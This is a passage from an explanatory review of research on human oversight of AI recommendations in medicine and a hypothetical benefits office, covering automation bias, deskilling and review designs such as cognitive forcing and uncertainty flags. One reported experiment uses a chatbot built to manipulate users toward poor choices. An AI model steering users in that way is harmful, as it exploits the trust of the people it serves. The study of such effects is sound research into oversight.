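By following the AI, the physicians also gave themselves less chance to see that it was wrong. In the experiment with the working drug, they left an average of only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. They could still have compared the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered equally often. The physicians' stated trust in the AI, or in AI in general, had no significant effect on how they used the drug, so a trust questionnaire would not have identified the physicians most at risk of being misled.

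It is less clear that the physicians were unreasonable. They knew nothing about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The physicians probably assumed that somebody had already validated this one. Also, no group saw patients without labels, and people often credit useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the high ratings in the second experiment can't all be attributed to the AI. The ratings still matter for the benefits office, where feedback is much weaker because nobody finds out that a caseworker wrongly refused a claim unless the claimant appeals.

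### When people reject advice that is right

People also ignore correct recommendations. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five US cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, 100 of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases, but the cardiologists found only 83.8% of them with its help, compared with 79.4% on their own. The difference was not statistically significant.

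They would also have made some new mistakes, because the AI wrongly flagged 18 of the 50 patients with moderate narrowing, so 100 of its 118 flags were right. But the cases the cardiologists missed were mostly hard to recognise from the usual measurements, which is where help should have been most valuable. Two of the five cardiologists improved significantly, while one, who had been certified for more than five years, barely changed. Some of the paper's authors work for Echo IQ, the company behind the AI, and a study of five cardiologists from one hospital can't show how common such resistance is.

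A trial of GPT-4, now an old model, may be another example. According to Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through complex cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% while those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers proposed that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they hadn't tested this, and poor prompting could also explain the result.

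The evidence from clinics is mixed too. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese medical centres. A chatbot interviewed some of the patients and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis, which the specialist read just before the consultation. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who had no report, which suggests that the specialists did not simply copy the reports. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

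This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers didn't plant errors or measure what happened when the chatbot was wrong. A specialist can accept a mistaken diagnosis and still write it up in their own words. The reports and notes clearly disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, but the notes needed for a comparison were missing in about a quarter or more. Disagreement could be this low because the chatbot was usually right or because the specialists usually deferred to it.

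### Is it the AI or the wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that trials with planted errors show the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who reads a confident but mistaken opinion from a colleague will also do worse than one who reads a correct opinion. If they are right, a trial like Qazi and colleagues' measures how much bad advice hurts, and calling the result automation bias assumes an effect specific to machines that the trial did not test for.

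To separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of believing it came from an AI, researchers would have to give several groups of doctors the same wrong advice, changing only its supposed source, and give another group no advice. If doctors do equally badly whatever the supposed source, the information is responsible. If they do worse when they think the advice came from an AI, the AI's reputation also contributes. The group without advice would show how many mistakes doctors would have made anyway.

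In a 2021 study, Gaube and colleagues showed eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, with advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both the radiologists and the other doctors did far worse when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. The radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality but relied on it just as much.

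The objection seems largely right about the cause, at least for short pieces of advice on X-rays, but the question isn't fully settled. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used only correct advice, found higher accuracy when the advice was labeled as AI, which suggests that the source can sometimes matter. Neither experiment tested the long, articulate arguments that language models now write. A future experiment could test them by keeping the label the same and varying only the prose. It would also help to record which documents people open or where they look, because low accuracy shows that they accepted wrong advice but not that they stopped searching.

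The objection does little to reassure an organisation that depends on human review, because a wrong refusal that a caseworker approves is still wrong, even if a human colleague could have misled them equally well. The advice also arrives differently. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors typically ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, and can then talk it over. An AI recommendation may be on the screen from the start, for every patient.

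### What raises and lowers the rate

Expertise helps people resist wrong recommendations, though how much varies a lot between studies. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. Both groups trusted the wrong estimates less than the right ones, but early-stage residents still rated their confidence in the wrong ones at 3 out of 5, compared with 1 out of 5 for advanced residents.

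Results from ten advanced residents reading text give little reason for optimism, given that even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study lost almost half of their accuracy when the advice was wrong. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, 28% of the radiologists got the diagnosis wrong every time the advice was wrong, compared with 42% of the less specialised doctors. Expertise may also have a drawback, since Playford and colleagues' more experienced cardiologists seemed less willing to accept correct advice, although that difference was not statistically significant.

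Wrong advice is also more dangerous when it is difficult to check. Some of the largest effects in Gaube and colleagues' experiment came from cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places where doctors often miss things. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI has improved cancer screening more than open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the explanation directly. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in a moment, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

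A heavy workload can make people either more or less likely to accept AI recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a task demands more time and attention than people have, they may accept the AI's output without checking it. But Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the number of alerts grows. These claims are compatible if busy people do whatever takes the least effort, whether that is approving a refusal or dismissing a warning.

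Accountability also depends on what is recorded. Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists in one session that the AI's results would be kept on record, and in another that they would not. When the AI's wrong results would be kept, the radiologists sent more healthy patients for unnecessary scans (86.0% against 80.5%) and missed more cancers (33.0% against 26.7%), though the difference in missed cancers could easily be chance. The researchers' explanation is that agreeing with the AI looks safer if somebody might later discover a disagreement. An effective safeguard would hold people accountable for following the AI as well as for departing from it.

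### From the laboratory to the workplace

None of these percentages can be carried over to a real office or hospital. Researchers need many errors to study, so the advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' test cases and in half of the cases that Qazi and colleagues altered. Such frequent errors might make participants more suspicious than they would be at work, and so less likely to accept wrong advice. But participants can't harm a patient by being careless, and they rarely know the system well or have a patient they can question, which could make them more likely to accept it. There is no good way to work out the net effect from the experiments themselves.

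Direct evidence from workplaces is scarce. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, mentions a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined a ChatGPT-4o assistant that staff at 16 Kenyan clinics could consult during appointments in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. The clinicians appeared to have ignored 48 of these and adopted 25 fully and 42 partly, an acceptance rate of 58% if partial adoption is counted.

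The same clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all the appointments reviewed, so they were not accepting its advice automatically. The reviewers also had to infer from the notes what each clinician had adopted, and clinicians had chosen when to ask for advice. Follow-up found no injuries from the harmful recommendations. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report a later trial of 9,691 patients, which found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days. The researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the AI.

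## What does a reviewer add when the AI is usually right?

A reviewer can improve on an accurate AI only if they have information it lacks or do part of the job better, and can recognise when this matters. In the benefits office, the AI gets 960 of 1,000 files right, so before a caseworker opens a file, the odds are 24 to 1 that the recommendation is correct. To justify an override, the caseworker has to find something at least 24 times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. A payslip that contradicts the AI's earnings figure is easily strong enough evidence, but a feeling that the claimant sounds honest is not.

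Caseworkers with good knowledge can still make decisions worse overall if they overrule the AI too often. If they catch 20 of the AI's 40 errors, they reduce the total number of errors only if they overturn fewer than 20 of its 960 right recommendations, or about 2%. The caseworkers in the earlier example overturned 30 right recommendations, or about 3%, so the office made 50 wrong decisions instead of 40.

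### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

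That average conceals a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). The person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems. Two tasks from one study, which kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same, show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right, if errors are unrelated |
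|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column, calculated from the first two, is the score of someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI. The bird-watchers got close to it and the review-readers didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That probably explains part of the difference, but the review-readers' 55% is barely better than tossing a coin, so they had little knowledge to contribute. Much of their theoretical 88% comes from lucky guesses, which nobody could have identified as correct.

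Most of these experiments predate the spread of language models, and there was some reason to hope that newer systems would do better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the analysis for generative AI. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and finds much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

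The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The Swedish mammography trial, for instance, compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who didn't. *AutoAnalysis* also used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data, and its authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. In medicine, Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a separate 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models. It found potential benefits that depended on the task, with a lot of uncertainty remaining.

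In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), however, people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better than the model alone, which answered 71% of questions correctly. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, apparently because they drew useful material out of it and checked what it produced. That is a different job from approving a finished recommendation. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish cause.

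The experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical one gave people about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten included any such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.3), but when they got explanations without feedback, it tended to do worse (*g* = −0.31).

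Berger and colleagues call their evidence on feedback tentative. The positive estimate comes from 24 effect sizes, its range includes zero, and none of the studies varied feedback while holding everything else constant. Still, it is plausible that people can't learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong. If Berger and colleagues are right, the benefits office would have to create the feedback its caseworkers lack, for example by reporting the results of appeals or by planting known errors among real files.

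AI is becoming better than human experts at more and more work. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), experts with doctorates correctly answer about 65% of the questions on an advanced science benchmark, while the leading model scores about 94%. An expert who overrules that model on a hunch will usually be wrong.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

Suppose an upgrade cuts the benefits office's AI errors from 40 a day to 4. A caseworker who handles 50 files a day used to see two wrong recommendations daily and now sees one a week. The odds that a given recommendation is right rise from 24:1 to 249:1, so evidence that used to justify an override may no longer be strong enough. If caseworkers still catch half of the errors and still overturn about 3% of right recommendations, the office will make about 33 wrong decisions a day, compared with 4 if it followed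 every recommendation.

Reviewers will probably also catch a smaller share of the AI's errors when those errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

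A particular kind of error can be very rare even when errors in general are fairly common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A caseworker who is alert to wrong earnings figures, which come up every week, may therefore miss a case where two claimants with the same name have been confused, which comes up once a year.

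Some of these misses are easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses they can correct if given the chance. Holding refusal letters briefly so that caseworkers can withdraw them might help for the same reason. It would do little if the caseworker never opened the payslip. Reading a benefits file is also a different task from scanning a picture, so the miss rates may not apply.

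Reviewers may also have less reason to try. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which better AI weakens people's incentive to make an effort, because their effort is less likely to change the result. This effect can be strong, as in the benefits office, where independent review took about seven hours for each AI error it could correct when there were 40 errors a day, and would take about 70 hours if there were only 4.

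To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés using AI of differing quality. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and made worse judgements than those with the weaker AI. They also didn't improve with practice, while those with the weaker AI did. The task was unusual because recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, and the true scores came from an international test of adult skills (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). The experiment is therefore better evidence about effort than about how well recruiters hire.

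A better AI produces worse results only if reviewers' effort falls faster than the AI improves. Suppose an AI makes 40 errors, and caseworkers correct 25 and introduce none, which leaves 15. If a somewhat better AI makes 25 errors but the caseworkers relax and correct only 5, 20 remain. But if the AI makes only 4 errors, the office can't end up with more than 4 unless caseworkers overturn correct recommendations. Inattention is therefore a serious problem when the AI improves a little, but when it improves a lot, needless overrides are the bigger danger, and inattentive reviewers rarely make them.

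### Does using AI wear away the reviewer's skill?

A lost skill takes longer to rebuild than attention, which can recover by the next morning. The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

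The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A larger share of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate.

This was still a before-and-after comparison, and a lot else changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find, and that adjusting for known differences between patients probably left other differences uncorrected.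 Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if the patients or the workload had changed.

"Lost skill" is also an odd description of the result. Budzyń and colleagues rule out other effects of time partly because such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over so short a period. The same reasoning counts against rapid deskilling. A change in motivation or in how the doctors searched the screen seems more plausible, and the researchers suggest something similar. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably takes over one part. They consider this harmless unless the hospital fails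 to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or misleading. The original researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Norway that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, though some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

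The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be good for hospitals, but it would not help a reviewer who works with AI every day and has to notice its mistakes.

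*AI in medicine* (2026), a scoping review by Heudel and colleagues of deskilling among physicians, calls the evidence scarce but consistent across specialties. The evidence is scarce, but "consistent" seems too strong. The review mistakenly describes the Polish study as a randomised trial, and several of its other examples show doctors following wrong advice, which can happen without any loss of skill. Sánchez concludes more cautiously that the studies of harm from reliance don't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

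One of the review's examples doesn't involve AI but may be the most relevant to the benefits office. When the UK changed its method of cervical screening, the number of samples that specialists examined under a microscope fell by 80% to 85%, and the number of laboratories fell from 45 to 8. This threatened the supply of experts even if existing specialists kept their skills, because trainees no longer had enough cases to learn from. Similarly, a caseworker who joins the benefits office after the AI is introduced may never decide a claim unaided. If in ten years the staff would get 200 files in 1,000 wrong on their own instead of 100, the office's results could still look fine until the AI went down.

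Van de Sande et al. and the World Economic Forum both recommend regular practice without AI. This precaution takes few resources and would let an office measure whether its reviewers can still do the job, which is worth knowing whatever research finds about deskilling.

### Should an office keep a reviewer who lowers its accuracy?

With review, the benefits office makes 50 wrong decisions a day instead of 40, or 2,500 more over 250 working days, and it also has to pay the caseworkers. If a caseworker wrongly overturns the AI's recommendation to approve a valid claim, the claimant has a strong complaint, since the office could have avoided the mistake by following the recommendation. Managers may also see less need to examine the software closely when a person reviews its recommendations.

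The simplest reply is that counting errors this way gives them all equal weight. Suppose 18 of the 20 errors that caseworkers catch are wrong refusals, and 25 of the 30 they introduce are wrong grants. Review then leaves 13 fewer wrong refusals and 23 more wrong grants. If a wrong refusal does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong grant, which seems likely when a family's rent depends on the decision, review is worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy. The office could do better by letting caseworkers overturn only refusals. Total errors would fall from 50 to 47, and caseworkers would not have to read the grants.

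People also defend review because it makes someone accountable. According to Sánchez, an identified professional answers for a doctor's decision, while responsibility for an AI's decision is spread among developers, the organisation and users. But the benefits office can name someone to answer for its decisions without having them approve each one. A manager who chose the software, knows its error rate and can change how the office uses it is a better candidate than a caseworker who signs 50 files a day without time to judge them.

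Handling appeals is a better reason to keep human reviewers, and they are well suited to it. A claimant who objects to a refusal tells the office which file to look at and often supplies a fact the AI never had, such as the dates of a hospital stay. This makes both conditions for improving on the AI much easier to meet. But appeals can't replace all earlier checks, because some people never open the refusal letter or don't know they can object, and people who wrongly receive a grant have no reason to appeal.

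Unusual cases call for something similar. Suppose 30 of the day's files involve circumstances the software handles badly, and the AI gets 15 of these wrong where a caseworker would get 3 wrong. If caseworkers decide those 30 and leave the other 970 to the AI, the total falls from 40 errors to 28. This produces fewer errors than either blanket review or no review, but only if the office can find the 30 files. Some are easy to identify, such as claims with a hospital letter attached. Others look ordinary because the unusual fact isn't in the file, so even a caseworker who read all 1,000 files wouldn't find it.

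The remaining case is a breakdown, which can affect every file at once. On the bad day described earlier, the AI got 300 files wrong and review reduced this to 170, which is 130 fewer errors. Review adds 10 errors on an ordinary day, so it reduces errors overall only if more than one day in 14 is that bad. No sensible office would keep using software that failed so often. Watching the totals should reveal a large breakdown sooner and with less work than reading every file, although it would miss a fault that left the totals unchanged.

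Once the office has detected the fault, it still needs people who can take over. Deciding every file by hand takes more than 30 full-time caseworkers, and an office that dismissed them when the AI arrived can't rehire them the same day. It could instead plan to delay decisions, which may be tolerable for a day but not for a month. This is a good reason to pay to keep skilled staff, but not to have them click through recommendations, because that doesn't maintain their skills.

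The case for removing reviewers also depends on how many errors the AI makes, which the office can't measure without them. It can know that the AI makes 40 errors a day only if competent people have decided a sample of files independently and investigated where they and the AI disagreed. The figure goes out of date whenever the software, the rules or the claimants change. An office that is sure its AI outperforms its caseworkers has good reason to stop them from overriding it freely on routine files, but it still needs some of them to keep deciding claims independently.

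## Which review designs help people catch AI errors?

The most promising designs flag the cases reviewers should doubt, or make the AI's claims quick to check. Designs that only push people to think harder have had mixed results. People still accept many wrong recommendations under all of these designs.

### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* is a design that makes people think before accepting advice, for example by having them record their own answer first. Doctors used the idea before they had AI, through checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020), mental health professionals trained to avoid common reasoning errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes, but training in forcing strategies didn't help medical students in another experiment.

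Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built the forcing into the software in *To Trust or to Think*, the founding study for AI. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it chose the wrong ingredient to replace. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

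| Participants who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of wrong AI suggestions that people corrected, but people would have done much better on those meals without AI. The designs worked about equally well, so making people wait 30 seconds may help as much as making them give a full answer first.

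Overall accuracy barely changed, however. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that with forcing, participants got about 67% of meals right when the AI's suggestion was correct, compared with 72% without forcing. If that loss is real, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. The AI in the benefits office is wrong in one case in 25. This estimate is rough, because the one-point difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. Still, a trial with many planted errors can make a design that increases scepticism look more effective than it would be where errors are rarer.

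Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also handled the AI's errors better with designs they liked and trusted less, so an office that let its staff choose their favourite might end up with the one with which they miss the most errors. Riva, quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), expects professionals in fields such as healthcare to be more willing than consumers to put up with the friction. Forcing helped everyone find the right ingredient to remove, but only people who enjoy mental effort got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best substitute.

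### The heart-sound trial

Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't help in a trial that Schlicker and colleagues published in November 2026. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

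The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then simulated a malfunction. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of the malfunction.

The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI while it was working well. Once it started to fail, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working unaided. In the last block, participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, and those who saw it first scored 65%. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong in that block, so the group that decided first ended up agreeing with it on 48% of the recordings, after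 listening and judging for themselves.

Participants' first answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so the damage came when they revised those answers. Their confidence in their first answers fell anyway, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% accuracy figure led participants to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. The mistake is understandable, because a physician with only a mild doubt would be wise to defer to an AI that is right 96% of the time. But the AI's accuracy had fallen below that figure, and only 12.5% of participants reported the decline unprompted. Only 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

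The trial has several limits:

- Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results.
- They had no patient to examine and no other clinical information.
- The AI declined quickly, in the same order for everyone, to a level of failure that would be very unusual in a clinic.
- Nobody can tell whether the AI's errors or the mismatched pictures did more to produce the results in the last block.

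The groups were also small. Their accuracy changed differently over the four blocks, and that difference was statistically significant, but the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about 7 points. The gap is therefore weak evidence that deciding first does harm, though much better evidence that it isn't a dependable safeguard.

The first answers may still be useful to other people. In the last block, every correct first answer differed from the AI's. A hospital that counted such differences would have seen them rise sharply, even though the physicians then switched to the AI's answer in many of those cases. A benefits office that makes caseworkers decide first should therefore keep their first answers and have someone track how often they differ from the AI's.

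### Other forcing designs

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports another failure of forcing, in an experiment where 373 participants used a biased AI to help judge whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. None of the three forcing designs reduced the bias the AI introduced, and they did especially little for people who don't enjoy mental effort.

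Changing the form of the advice seems to have worked better on a similar task. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly varied his race and religion. A biased AI's recommendations swayed people's decisions, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the same kind of AI only attached a descriptive flag to some calls. With a flag, the reviewer still has to decide what to do. In the benefits office, the software could display "earnings differ from the payslip" without the word "refuse".

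Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer AI output. They gave 214 participants five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, a third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

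People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who answered the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but it did not reduce it significantly more than the "Proceed" button did. When they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of judging a plan correctly with the assumptions prompt were less than half the odds with the button. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment gives little reason to add either prompt.

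Interviews with 12 other people suggest that such prompts can make reviewers check more carefully. Several went back to the source material or read steps of the plan that they had skipped. One noticed that the AI's plan seemed to depend on information that the task hadn't provided. Reviewers need this kind of attention, but the larger experiment doesn't show that it reliably leads them to the error.

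Requiring people to respond to a warning may make it less effective. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them towards poor choices, such as an expensive hotel with low ratings. People with no protection followed 71.7% of these recommendations. A warning at the moment of the manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. With 30 people in each group, the study can't establish that the written reply weakened the warning, but it provides no evidence that the reply helped.

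The warnings changed people's behaviour but did not make them noticeably better at identifying manipulation. Four-fifths of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. A reviewer can evidently benefit from a warning without being able to explain what was wrong, but an office that must justify its overrides would also need the explanation.

### Telling reviewers which cases to doubt

Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial found that planted errors misled trained physicians, tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training received six written cases, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

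Half of the physicians also received a two-part "nudge". They saw how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, and each recommendation came with an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light. The researchers produced the score and light by averaging the ratings of three AI models from different families. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

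This is a useful gain, and glancing at a coloured light takes almost no time. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the improvement on those cases was about 15 points. But the range is wide, and the trial can't show whether the light or the benchmark figure worked because it presented them together. The light seems the likelier cause, since the benchmark figure is the same for every case and so can't help identify the wrong ones. In the heart-sound trial, a general accuracy figure may even have made matters worse.

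The light also gave the physicians new information, effectively a second opinion on each recommendation. Their higher scores may therefore be due more to the other models spotting errors than to the physicians being more vigilant. If all three models had missed an error, the light would have been green and might have discouraged the physician from checking.

An AI can also mark its own answers as uncertain. Suppose the benefits software marks 100 of the day's 1,000 files this way, and 30 of its 40 errors are among them. On a marked file, the odds that the recommendation is right fall from 24 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, so the caseworker needs far less evidence to justify an override. On the 900 unmarked files, the odds rise to 89 to 1, and the ten errors there become even harder to catch. Showing uncertainty can therefore help a great deal on marked files, but it can also encourage people to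 relax on unmarked ones.

Designs that use the AI's confidence depend on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, and on people acting on the difference. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure, and people did no better with it than with an explanation alone. Words may work better than numbers. Welzel and Vincent (2026) report in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that Kim and colleagues found people relied less on wrong answers when the AI began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the exact wording.

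### Explanations and links to evidence

People often take an AI's explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, though the explanation is supposed to help them see where it went wrong. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give to language models, cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations lead people to overestimate how accurate a model's answers are.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh effort against benefits when choosing whether to solve a task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. Accepting is the easiest, so people will check only if checking is easy enough or the stakes are high enough. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer less work than solving the task, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary.

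This explains many disappointing results. In the trial with 457 hospital clinicians, showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced a biased model did not significantly reduce the harm the model did. A doctor who sees a highlighted area still has to decide whether it shows pneumonia, which was the original task. By contrast, a caseworker can check an explanation such as "refused because March earnings were above the limit" against a single payslip.

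*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tried to combine explanations with forcing by leaving out part of the explanation so that people would have to complete the reasoning themselves. In one study, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. That fits the cost-benefit account, since people given only part of a useful explanation have more work left to do.

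An easy check doesn't help if people don't think to make it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised in a picture. People could have compared the list with the picture and noticed that a starchy ingredient was missing, but with the ordinary designs they found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. They probably checked whether the suggested swap made sense, which it did, but not whether the AI had missed an ingredient.

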